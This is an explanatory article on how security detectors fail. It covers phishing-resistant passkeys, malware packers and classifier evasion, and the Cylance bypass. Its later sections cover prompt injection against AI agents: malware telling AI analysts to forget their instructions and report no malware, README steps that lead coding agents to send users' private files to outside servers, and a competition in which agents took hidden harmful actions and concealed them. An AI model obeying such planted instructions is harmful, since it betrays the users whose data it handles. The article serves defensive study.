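Suppose an employee follows a link in a convincing file-sharing notice and reaches a perfect copy of the company's sign-in page, at an address that differs by one letter. Even if the employee doesn't notice the difference, the browser has no passkey to offer for that address. The attacker could request a challenge from the real website and pass it on through the copy, but the login would still fail at the third step. The employee also can't give the private key away by mistake, because people never see or type their private keys.

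Passwords and one-time codes from a phone are not tied to a website's address as a passkey is, so people can type them into any page. Microsoft describes Tycoon2FA, a phishing service for rent that was built to defeat such codes. A password manager that fills in passwords only on the correct website offers some of a passkey's protection, but its user can still copy the password into a fake page.

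Passkeys protect only the login. They would not stop someone from typing a card number into a fake delivery page or opening a malicious attachment.

### Results so far, and what attackers tried next

Passkeys are now common. Microsoft's *World Passkey Day* (2026) cites an industry estimate of 5 billion in use and reports that phishing-resistant logins cover 99.6% of users and devices inside the company. Signing in to Microsoft's services takes an average of 8 seconds with a passkey and 69 seconds with a password and a second factor, according to *Passkeys not perfect getting better*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. These figures are evidence that people can and do use passkeys, but they do not measure how much fraud passkeys prevent.

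In early 2025, criminals in Japan began hijacking online brokerage accounts in large numbers. Kirui's *Japan's Online Brokerage Fraud Drops 21% in May* (2025) reported that they sold the owners' investments and bought thinly traded stocks they already held, to manipulate the price. Monthly hijacked logins peaked at 5,484 in April 2025 and fell to 160 in June 2026, according to the regulator's *インターネット取引サービスへの不正アクセス・不正取引の発生状況* (Financial Services Agency, 2026). Over the same period, the value of fraudulent sales fell from about 162.5 billion yen a month to about 0.7 billion.

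In October 2025 the Financial Services Agency (2026) revised its guidelines to require phishing-resistant logins, such as passkeys, and gave brokers until the end of June 2026 to comply. But hijacked logins had already fallen to 325 by September 2025. They rose to 776 in October and then declined unevenly. The timing is consistent with phishing-resistant logins helping to keep fraud low, but something else must explain most of the fall. Some criminals may also have moved to other targets. Losses from online banking fraud in Japan reached a record 10.4 billion yen or so in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Record $65 million lost in online banking fraud in Japan in 2025* (2026).

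Attackers also use the real sign-in page. TechRadar's *State actors are abusing OAuth device codes* describes a method in which the victim visits a genuine Microsoft page and unknowingly approves the attacker's access to the account. A passkey does not help, because the address is correct and the victim is deceived about what they are approving. Okta's *Device code phishing* (2026) cites a security firm that counted a 15-fold rise in such attacks on Microsoft 365 users since the start of the year. The security company Proofpoint advises organizations to block the sign-in method that these attacks exploit.

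Account recovery is another weak point. Every service needs a way to let people back in when they lose their devices, and Microsoft warns that attackers impersonate users to request new credentials. Microsoft plans to stop accepting security questions for password resets in its business login service in January 2027. It now also offers a recovery process that checks a government ID and the user's face, which again relies on a detector to distinguish real users from impostors.

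## Malware that passes as ordinary software

A passkey does not protect an employee who opens a malicious attachment. Once an attachment gets past the mail filter, the main remaining safeguard is often antivirus software, which tries to detect malicious files before they run. Traditional antivirus software looks for signatures, which are pieces of code or data unique to a known malicious program. Many newer products add a classifier, which is trained on a large collection of labeled files and can flag malware that nobody has analyzed yet. Both methods usually rely on static analysis, which examines a file without running it.

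### What a packer does

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and puts it in a new file with a short unpacking routine. When someone opens the new file, the routine restores the original program in memory and starts it, and the user notices no difference.

A scanner that reads a packed file before it runs finds mostly the unpacking routine, some headers and a block of data that looks random. Signatures from the original code no longer match. Using the same packer on unrelated programs can make them look alike, and a single program can look quite different depending on which packer was used. The most elaborate packers restore only one fragment of the program at a time, sometimes a single instruction.

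Honest developers use packers to stop people from copying their code or getting around license checks. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, in *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (2020), examined files that a security company had collected from customers over about three years. Packed programs made up 75% of the malware and up to half of the harmless software. They cite an earlier study of 3 million downloads in which 58% of malicious files and 54% of harmless ones used known packers. In the naive Bayes formula for spam, a feature with those frequencies would add only log(0.58/0.54), or about 0.07, to a file's score, so packing by itself is very weak evidence of harm.

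### What classifiers learn from packed files

Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether a classifier can use the file alone to tell if a packed program is malicious. They assembled 50,724 Windows programs that had circulated in 2017, and discarded any that their three sources labeled differently. All the malicious programs were packed, as were about three quarters of the harmless ones. The researchers then ran the whole collection through nine widely used packers and one of their own, which produced another 341,444 files in which harmless and malicious programs were packed with the same tools. The classifiers could use 56,543 features, including header fields, imported functions, printable text and short sequences of bytes.

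A classifier trained on unpacked harmless programs and packed malware wrongly flagged 2.6% of unpacked harmless programs and 23.4% of packed ones. Another test used one group of packers for the harmless training files and a different group for the malicious ones, then swapped the groups in the test files. Accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.57%, compared with about 50% for guessing, because the classifier was recognizing packers instead of malware.

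The classifiers did surprisingly well when harmless and malicious programs were processed with the same packers. With one packer at a time, they flagged between 4% and 10% of harmless programs and missed between 3% and 9% of malicious ones. They could do this because most packers leave traces of the original program. Many keep a record of the tools that built it, for example, and that record alone was enough for 89% accuracy on files from the commercial packer Themida. The record doesn't show what a program does, and it helped only because the malware in this collection tended to have different records from the harmless software. A malware author could alter or remove the record.

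Clues like these often failed with unfamiliar packers. The researchers left each packer out of the training data in turn and tested the classifier on that packer's files. The false positive rate was between 5% and 17% for six of the nine packers, but 44%, 47% and 83% for the other three. A classifier trained on all nine also missed about 42% of the packed malware in the original 2017 collection. That result may matter most in practice, since malware authors often prefer to write their own packers.

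The researchers' own packer encrypted the entire program. A classifier trained on files packed with it still reached 73% accuracy, mainly by using file size and how random the contents looked. The harmless programs in the collection happened to be larger. Once the researchers removed those two features and chose the others from balanced data, accuracy dropped to 50%. If a wrapper hides every difference between harmless and malicious programs, a static detector will flag both at the same rate, whatever its threshold.

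Some commercial products were close to that point even with ordinary packers. In February 2019, the researchers submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious programs packed with each packer to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. They recorded the verdicts of six engines described as using machine learning on static features alone. These are the results for Themida, which legitimate software companies use.

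| Engine | Harmless programs flagged | Malicious programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 78% |
| 2 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 77% | 76% |
| 4 | 84% | 84% |
| 5 | 68% | 66% |
| 6 | 86% | 86% |

The engines flagged harmless programs about as often as malicious ones, so even where the detection rate was respectable, a verdict gave almost no information about whether the packed program was malicious. The results for the other packers were similar, and Aghakhani and colleagues conclude that the engines detect packing instead of maliciousness.

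Customers probably saw fewer false alarms than the table shows, because the researchers had packed the harmless programs themselves. An antivirus company can more easily recognize a popular packed product than a repacked copy that no customer has ever installed. The test is also several years old and covers only Windows programs.

### Running the program and watching it

A packed program has to unpack itself before it can do anything else, so analysts usually counter packing by running the file in a sandbox and watching what it does. A sandbox is an isolated, usually virtual computer where malware can do no lasting damage. A sandbox can detect unpacking directly, because the program writes new code into memory and then jumps to it. It can also record which files the program changes and which network addresses it contacts, however thoroughly packing hid the code.

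Running a file in a virtual machine takes far more computing power than reading it. When Aghakhani and colleagues wrote, VirusTotal was receiving over 680,000 new files a day, and running them all would have required a great many virtual machines.

Malware can also check whether it is in a sandbox. If it finds signs of a virtual machine, it can stop or do something harmless. Aghakhani and colleagues ran into this problem while preparing their data. Using two systems that run programs and several static tools, they had found no packing in 5,752 malicious files. They then examined 20 of them by hand, found unpacking routines in 18, and discarded the whole set.

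A program may also wait for a certain date or input before it does any harm, and a sandbox records only what happens during one run. If nothing suspicious happens in that run, the detector has to rely on the file's appearance. Malware that does run in full can try to imitate normal behavior, as Wagner and Soto's padded attack did. Aghakhani and colleagues recommend analyzing both the file and its behavior, so that an attacker has to defeat both kinds of analysis.

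### Cohen's proof

Better classifiers and sandboxes can reduce these errors, but no program can eliminate them all. Fred Cohen proved this in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), using "virus" to mean a program that infects other programs. He supposed that a perfect detector, D, existed, and described a program that runs D on itself and then does the opposite of what D predicts.

- If D labels the program a virus, the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus.
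- If D labels the program harmless, the program infects another one, so it is a virus.

D is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist. Keeping D secret would not help, because the argument requires only that such a program could exist, even if no one ever writes it.

*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) reaches the same conclusion from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose someone takes any program, redirects its changes to a temporary copy of the computer's files so that it can't infect anything, and adds an infection step at the end. The combined program is a virus exactly when the original program finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

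Cohen thought that detecting viruses by their behavior would run into the same problem as detecting them by their appearance. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, can compile a new version of itself, so it counts as a virus under Cohen's definition, though a legitimate one. Whether a compiler does harm depends on its input, so a detector would have to judge that input by its appearance.

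The proof shows only that any detector that always gives an answer must be wrong about at least one program. It doesn't establish how many errors the detector will make, or whether they will involve programs that anyone would ever write. As Evans points out, a detector could still be right nearly all the time. It could even catch every virus if it also flagged harmless programs. Cohen noted that any particular virus can be detected, although any particular detector can also be evaded. The proof therefore can't explain why six commercial engines flagged most of the harmless packed programs they received.

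The proof also leaves room for safeguards that limit what a program can do. One example is Evans's temporary copy, where a program's changes all disappear when it finishes. The program cannot infect anything permanently, and nobody has to predict what it will try. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a system that monitors and blocks behavior could not be perfect. This does not contradict Cohen, because the two are discussing different tasks. A monitor that blocks every attempt to modify another program will stop all viruses, but also compilers and software updates. Cohen's difficulty appears when the monitor has to let legitimate changes through.

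### An exemption for a video game

Games often trigger false alarms in antivirus software. Their developers pack and obfuscate them to prevent cheating and copying, so the games share many features with malware. BlackBerry Cylance, whose antivirus product PROTECT relied heavily on a neural network, responded by whitelisting certain families of programs. In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security company Skylight Cyber announced that they had used this exemption to get malware past PROTECT.

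Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) describes how Ashkenazy and Zini tricked PROTECT, Cylance's antivirus product. PROTECT scored each file from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless). Ashkenazy and Zini studied a copy of the product to learn what influenced the score. They then took strings (short pieces of text) from a whitelisted online game and added them to known malware, without changing the malicious code. The score of WannaCry, ransomware that had crippled hospitals in 2017, rose from −1,000 to 545, and that of Mimikatz, a popular hacking tool, rose from −799 to 998.

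The hypothetical spam filter with the invoice numbers failed in the same way, because enough reassuring features outweighed every warning sign. Cylance chose to trust a game, but its model recognized the game by features that anyone could copy into another file. A whitelist of cryptographic hashes would not have covered malware with a few of the game's strings attached, but Cylance would have had to update the list whenever one of the games changed. A model like that of Fleshman and colleagues, in which no feature can make a file look more harmless, would also have resisted the strings, but the false alarms on games would probably have returned.

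Accounts of how often the method worked differ.

| Source of the figure | Share of malicious files that passed |
|---|---|
| Skylight, as reported by SecurityWeek | Over 83% of 384 |
| Vice | About 84% |
| Skylight's summary of its own work | Close to 90% of 384 |
| CERT Coordination Center, citing reports | About 85% |
| Cylance's internal tests | 50% |

The 83% figure appears in SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus*. Skylight's summary, in the AI Incident Database, adds that the method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019. The first four figures all seem to describe Skylight's tests, and "close to 90%" looks like generous rounding. Cylance's figure comes from *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University.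 This figure is harder to compare because the notice does not describe the files that Cylance tested.

An attacker with a copy of the product can test an altered file before using it, and can try another malicious program if the first one fails, which makes the difference between 50% and 85% less important. The CERT Coordination Center judged that either figure meant little effort for the attacker and that even unsophisticated attackers could use the method.

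BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the problem but disputed that the bypass was universal. It said the technique defeated one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". Ashkenazy and Zini had anticipated that other parts of the product might stop the malware once it started running, so they ran altered files on a virtual machine with PROTECT installed. According to Vice, PROTECT did not catch the files. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, told Vice that the product also used signatures and hand-written rules, but that the AI took precedence.

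### Cylance's repair, and what CERT thought of it

Cylance issued a patch on July 21, three days after Skylight's announcement. The company described three changes:

1. The parser, which extracts features from a file before the model scores it, now looks for signs of tampering and keeps manipulated features from affecting the score.
2. The model now detects when certain features carry a disproportionate weight.
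3. Cylance removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

CERT expected the patch to stop the particular strings that Skylight had used and to make similar tricks harder to find, but it wrote, "we do not expect an easy solution". It considered relying too much on specific details a common weakness of machine learning, and thought the features Cylance had kept would almost certainly leave attackers enough to work with. CERT based this judgment on other fields, where researchers had fooled similar neural networks that recognize faces or read road scenes for self-driving cars. It admitted that it knew of no public evidence on whether files are equally easy to manipulate.

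Files seem harder to manipulate than images in some ways. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* that altered malware must still work, whereas any change to a pixel leaves a valid picture. But adding text to the end of a program is one of the easy changes. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* that an attacker's success depends largely on how freely they can alter a file. Removing the features that are easiest to change, as Cylance did, is therefore sensible, but it also removes information that may have helped the model recognize legitimate software.

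Ashkenazy doubted that Cylance could remove the bias toward games without losing accuracy elsewhere, because the bias existed to address the product's false alarms about games. Permeh expected retraining to be quick. The speed of the patch supports Permeh, but it doesn't show whether the product became less accurate on games.

Skylight and CERT both recommended using machine learning alongside older methods such as signatures. This would help with known malware, including WannaCry, because added strings leave the original code in place for a signature to match. It would help less with new malware, which classifiers are mainly used to catch. Gregory Webb, chief executive of the security company Bromium, told SecurityWeek that the case called into question the idea of sorting code into good and bad. Bromium sold a product that isolates programs instead of judging them, so Webb had a commercial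 interest in that conclusion.

### Evasive files in 2025 and 2026

Malware classifiers now do well on ordinary malware but much worse on malicious files that other detectors have missed. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. Their classifier, trained on files from the first 52 weeks, detected 94.48% of the malware from the last 12 weeks at a false positive rate of 1%.

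Joyce and colleagues also set aside 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first. At least five unrelated products flagged each file when VirusTotal scanned it again a month or more later. For these files, the researchers give a precision-recall score instead of a detection rate. Precision is the share of flagged files that are actually malicious, and recall is the detection rate. The score summarizes precision across all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of malicious files in the test.

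| Malware in the test | Malicious share of all files | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary malware from the last 12 weeks | 50% | 0.997 |
| Families that were not in the training data | 0.9% | 0.90 |
| Files that every product missed at first | 2.0% | 0.57 |

Something about the evasive files themselves made them hard to detect. Their rarity can't explain the drop to 0.57, because the new families made up an even smaller share of their test and the classifier still scored 0.90 on them. Rarity does make a high score harder to reach. With 303,000 harmless files in the test, a false positive rate of only 1% means about 3,000 false alarms, nearly half the number of evasive files. A high score was much easier to reach on the ordinary malware because half of the files in that test were malicious.

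Classifiers specialized for one file type scored from 0.24 for Android apps to 0.85 for programs built with Microsoft's .NET on the evasive files. The general classifier scored 0.76 on the same Android apps, so the 0.24 may reflect a weak specialized classifier more than unusually good disguises.

The classifiers were simple, untuned baselines, so a commercial product might do better. Poor results are also unsurprising on files chosen because about 70 other detectors had missed them. Joyce and colleagues did not determine how each file escaped detection. Some may have imitated harmless software, and others may have been new.

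The researchers' labeling method could also miss the best-disguised malware. They labeled a file harmless if no product flagged it when VirusTotal scanned it again. Malware that evaded every product until then would count as harmless in both the tests and the training data. The opposite error is also possible. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10 with Themida, and more than ten products on VirusTotal flagged 564 of them. EMBER2024 required detections from at least five unrelated products for a malicious label, so some harmless packed programs may be labeled malicious. A classifier trained on such labels can learn the antivirus products' mistakes and still appear accurate when researchers test it against the same labels.

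High scores are generally hard to interpret because collections differ. Vitale, Caballero and colleagues note that many studies report almost perfect results but differ in how they label files, which features they extract and even what they count as a malware family. *EMBER2024* is useful partly because other researchers can test their own classifiers on the same files. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) also reports that the released classifier performed substantially worse on the evasive set.

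Training classifiers on disguised files, an obvious remedy, can make them less accurate on other files. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on standard collections did substantially worse on a heavily obfuscated one. When the researchers added those obfuscated files to the training data, the classifiers did worse on another large collection. Earlier, Šrndić and Laskov found that training on one kind of disguised PDF gave little protection against a different disguise.

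### Malware that addresses the AI analyst

Analysts have begun to give suspicious programs to language models, which can often explain in seconds what the code does. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) describes a malicious program that someone in the Netherlands had uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal earlier that month. Its author had included a passage in English telling any AI model that read the code to forget its previous instructions and report that it had found no malware.

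The trick failed on both models Check Point tried, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which ignored the text and continued their analysis. This was a weak test of the general idea, since the passage was clumsy and the program looked unfinished. It printed the data it collected to the screen instead of sending it to anyone. The program also checked for signs of a virtual machine in six ways, so its author was trying to evade sandboxes as well as AI models.

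The message imitated an instruction from the person who had asked for the analysis, which makes it an indirect prompt injection. Unlike the game strings in the Cylance case, it did nothing to make the program look like ordinary software. It was also a clue that the program was malicious, because legitimate software has no reason to contain an instruction for an AI model to report that the software is free of malware. A simple rule could flag that wording, although an attacker could rephrase it.

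Check Point Research expects more and better attempts of this kind as security products come to rely on language models. Sandboxes had already led malware authors to develop hundreds of evasion techniques. An attacker can trick a model that only reads code into giving a wrong verdict. Some analysts also let their models run commands, and an attacker who took control of such a model could use it to act on the analyst's computer.

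## Setup instructions that redirect a coding agent

The malware author in Check Point's case put an instruction for an AI model inside a program, where it looked out of place. An attacker who targets a coding agent, an AI model that writes, installs and runs software for its user, can put one where instructions are normally found. To install a project, the agent usually starts with the README, a setup guide that lists packages to download, settings to change and scripts to run. An agent that ignored these steps could not install the project.

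Suppose one step in a README is to run a script that fetches updates. In a malicious project, the script also copies the user's private files to a stranger's server. The README can be identical to one from an honest project, so nobody can tell which project is malicious by reading it. A safeguard that blocked commands in setup guides would block nearly every setup guide.

*You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an attacker can plant such a step: publishing a project and promoting it to developers, proposing a change to a popular project's documentation and hoping reviewers overlook the added step, and altering a page that a README links to. In each case the attacker only edits text and needs no access to the victim's computer.

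### 500 README files with an added step

Kao and colleagues built a test called ReadSecBench to measure how often agents follow steps like these. They collected 500 real READMEs from the code-sharing site GitHub, 100 for each of five programming languages. In each setup or requirements section, they added instructions to send a private file to an outside server. One person inserted the text, and two others judged whether it looked plausible there.

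The main experiments used Anthropic's computer-use agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. The agent could run commands, open files and connect to the internet. An attack counted as a success only if the private data reached the outside server, which the researchers controlled. That happened in up to 85% of trials. The programming language, the position of the added text and its share of the README made little difference.

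The researchers varied the attack in three ways.

| What they varied | Versions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Direct command, suggestion, team request, company policy | Direct commands worked best |
| Location | In the README itself, or one to five links away | Success peaked at one or two links and then fell |
| Type of action | System command, use of an application such as cloud storage, email to a colleague | Commands and applications worked about equally well, and email much less often |

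The agent refused polite suggestions more often than orders, even though a suggestion might seem less suspicious. In its logs, it tended to treat a suggestion as an optional step and skip it. Refusal rates for team requests and appeals to company policy fell between those for suggestions and orders.

This suggests that the trusted document helped the attacker more than polite wording did. Setup guides are mostly commands, so a blunt command also blends in better than a tactful request. The evidence is indirect, though, because Kao and colleagues did not place the same commands in a document that an agent has less reason to obey, such as a product review. The agent may also skip harmless steps that look optional.

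### The same theft by a different route

In a more detailed breakdown, success depended heavily on the type of action. Uploading the private file through an application worked in six of seven trials when the instruction was in the README, and in all seven when it was one or two links away. Emailing the file worked in only one or two of seven trials at each distance. With so few trials, the true rate behind a result of six out of seven could be anywhere from about half to nearly 100%, but the gap between uploading and emailing is too large to dismiss.

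Kao and colleagues found that the agent refused far more often when the instruction involved email. They suggest that models have learned to treat email as risky but not equivalent operations on files. If so, the refusals depended on a surface feature. An attacker who meets a refusal can simply ask for an upload instead, and the victim loses the same file.

The researchers also propose that agents follow at most one level of links, because attacks succeeded less often at greater depths. This limit would probably not help much. Uploads worked at least six times out of seven both when the instruction was in the README and when it was one link away, so an attacker would put it in either place.

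### Other models and other agents

To test other models, the researchers built a simulated agent whose tools included functions that would leak private data. They ran it on 150 of the altered READMEs with each of four models: Gemini Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-oss-20b and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Depending on the model, the agent called one of the leaking functions in 46% to 79% of cases. No data was leaked, so these rates measure how often the agent followed the instruction, not how often data was stolen. All four models are well behind those of late 2026.

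Three other agents tried to carry out the added instructions but did not complete the theft. One of them, OpenDevin, found the right file and issued the right command, but its sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. Kao and colleagues call this a gap in capability rather than a security success, since the agent had been fooled. Still, the sandbox protected the user's private file without evaluating the README's content.

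### Fifteen readers who noticed nothing

A person who reviews a README before an agent uses it may miss the added step. Kao and colleagues recruited 15 people, mostly graduate students in technical fields at a European university, and gave each three altered READMEs. None identified the added instructions as suspicious. In 24 of the 45 reviews, they noted nothing abnormal. In 18 they mentioned only grammar or awkward phrasing, and in three they expressed a vague sense that something was inappropriate.

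The researchers had asked readers to point out sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal. They deliberately did not mention security, because they wanted to see what people notice in an ordinary reading. The result is relevant to a volunteer who glances over a proposed change to a project's documentation, but it gives little evidence about a reviewer who is looking for an attack. The group was also small. Even if one reader in ten would notice the added step, there is about a one in five chance that nobody in a group of 15 would.

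### Detectors that read the README first

The researchers then tested automatic detectors on three types of README: harmless ones, ones with the payload in the text, and ones that linked to the payload. They used 12 scanners from the LLM Guard toolkit, which they describe as rule-based, and six language models. Each model received one short instruction to decide whether the README was safe.

| Detector | Harmless files flagged | Payload in the README | Payload behind a link |
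|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner for personal details | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Scanner for code | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Scanner for banned words | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Scanner for prompt injection | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

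The other eight scanners detected none of the attacks. This is unsurprising for several of them, which are designed to detect unrelated content such as competitors' names, toxic language or negative sentiment.

The code scanner flagged 90% of harmless READMEs because nearly all setup guides contain code. It flagged malicious ones at exactly the same rate, so its verdicts didn't help tell the two apart, much like the antivirus engines' verdicts on packed programs. The banned-word scanner used a default list that included "test" and "hello", which are common in software documentation.

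With only a minimal prompt, the language models GPT-4o and o3 flagged 90% of the READMEs that contained a payload and none of the harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close. These results are better than the paper's summary suggests, since Kao and colleagues conclude that neither type of detector works reliably without an unacceptable number of false positives. Sending a private file to an outside server doesn't fit the purpose of a setup guide, and a language model can often recognize that.

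These three models missed most payloads behind links. The researchers had asked the models only whether the README was safe, and a README that links to the payload contains little to flag. An obvious improvement is to check every linked page when the agent opens it, although this would not help with a harmless-looking command that runs a harmful script.

The detectors also produced no false positives, but the test was probably too small for this to mean much. Every rate in the results is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that each detector was tested on only about ten files of each type. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of harmless files would usually flag none out of ten. If one README in a thousand were malicious, that detector would raise about 55 false alarms for each attack it caught, even if it detected 90% of attacks.

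### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Agents resisted attacks far better in a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with support from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

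Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task and let the participant write part of something the agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or the description of a proposed code change. The participant had to make the agent take a specific harmful action. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might add a backdoor, a hidden way into the software. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to conceal the action, because many users read only that reply.

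Attacks succeeded least often against coding agents, at 2.5%, compared with 3.1% against agents that operate a screen and 4.8% against agents that use other tools. The organizers based the coding scenarios on records of real coding sessions, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that these scenarios may have resembled the models' safety training.

Participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

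The most successful strategy, at 4.3%, was to write text that resembled the model's own reasoning. This imitates a source that the model trusts more than any document, whereas the attack in ReadSecBench imitates a harmless part of a document.

When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten. A single success or failure is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous an attack is.

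### Why 85% and 0.5% don't conflict

The two studies counted different things, so the difference between their rates does not show that agents had become over a hundred times safer.

| | ReadSecBench | Public competition |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the attacks | Researchers, who checked that each one looked plausible | 464 people with varying experience |
| What counted as an attempt | One run of a finished attack | Every try, including rough drafts |
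| What counted as a success | Private data reached an outside server | The agent took a specific harmful action and, in most scenarios, concealed it |
| What the attacker could see | Nothing of the agent's session | The whole conversation up to that point |
| Models | Mainly Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 models, most of them newer |

Some of these differences raise the competition's rate and others lower it. Participants knew the exact action they had to trigger and could see much of what the agent had been doing, which real attackers usually can't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn. But participants also had to conceal the action, which made success harder, and the rate is lowered by including all of the beginners' failed experiments.

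The choice of denominator alone changes the success rate by a factor of four. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of their attempts. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Kao and colleagues, by contrast, compared several ways of wording their instructions and used the most effective one in the remaining experiments, so their 85% is closer to the success rate of an attacker's best effort.

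### Newer models in late 2026

Models have become more resistant since both studies. Developers publish test results in the system cards that accompany new models. The Decoder reports that attackers with 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, which was released in July 2026. Digital Applied (2026) reports that, in coding tests, attacks that adapted to the model's defenses succeeded 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5.

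Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as the company's most robust up to then on an external injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Cheaper models have improved too. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, covers the October release of Claude Haiku 5.5, a model designed for quick, repetitive work.

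In OpenAI's tests, instructions in the material an agent reads (indirect attacks) were harder to resist than instructions from a hostile user (direct attacks). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, which failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of indirect attacks.

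Low rates may partly reflect old tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that the company's latest models do so well on the commonly used robustness tests that these tests no longer reveal much. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a newer benchmark, adds attacks based on real incidents to long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. The attackers' goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. Attacks succeeded least often against Gemini 4 Carbon, at 2.4%. Among the leading developers' newest models, the next lowest rates were 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, though the margins of error for these two overlap. The highest rate was 91.4%, for Grok 4.5.

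PromptArmor is a security company, so it benefits commercially from high figures, just as developers benefit from low ones. The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on the test. VentureBeat gives an example, included in the table, from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
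| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, up to 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | FrontierBreach | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | FrontierBreach | 10.0% |

The graphical results for Claude Opus 4.6 were measured without additional safeguards. With them, attackers still succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time. A single-attempt success rate is also a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once within 20 attempts, but the actual rate without safeguards was 78.6% after 200. Attacks probably succeed quickly in some scenarios and fail in others however often they are repeated, so an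 average describes neither well.

None of these tests used the READMEs from ReadSecBench, so they don't show how often a current agent would follow the instructions in them. The zero for Claude Opus 4.6 in coding suggests that the rate could be far below 85%, at least for attacks its developers anticipated.

### One attack that worked most of the time

Attackers also look for weaknesses in particular coding agents. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger claims to have found an attack on Anthropic's coding agent that worked 80% of the time, despite a protective mode that Anthropic had recently made the default.

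This is one researcher's count for one attack, and it need not contradict the low rates in Anthropic's tests, which average over many attacks that mostly fail. If one attack in 1,000 works 80% of the time and the other 999 never work, the average success rate is 0.08%. An attacker who learns which one works has no reason to use the others.

### An injection written as a routine work email

Agents read many kinds of text besides documentation during a task. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attacker's email looked like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring, with a friendly greeting and a list of tasks such as finishing job descriptions and checking a budget with the finance department. The list also included the payload, an instruction to find an employee's name and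 address and submit them to what the email called a compliance system.

In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails for information about a process for new employees. As with a README, the user had asked the agent to use the material that contained the payload. A real colleague might have sent some of the tasks in the email.

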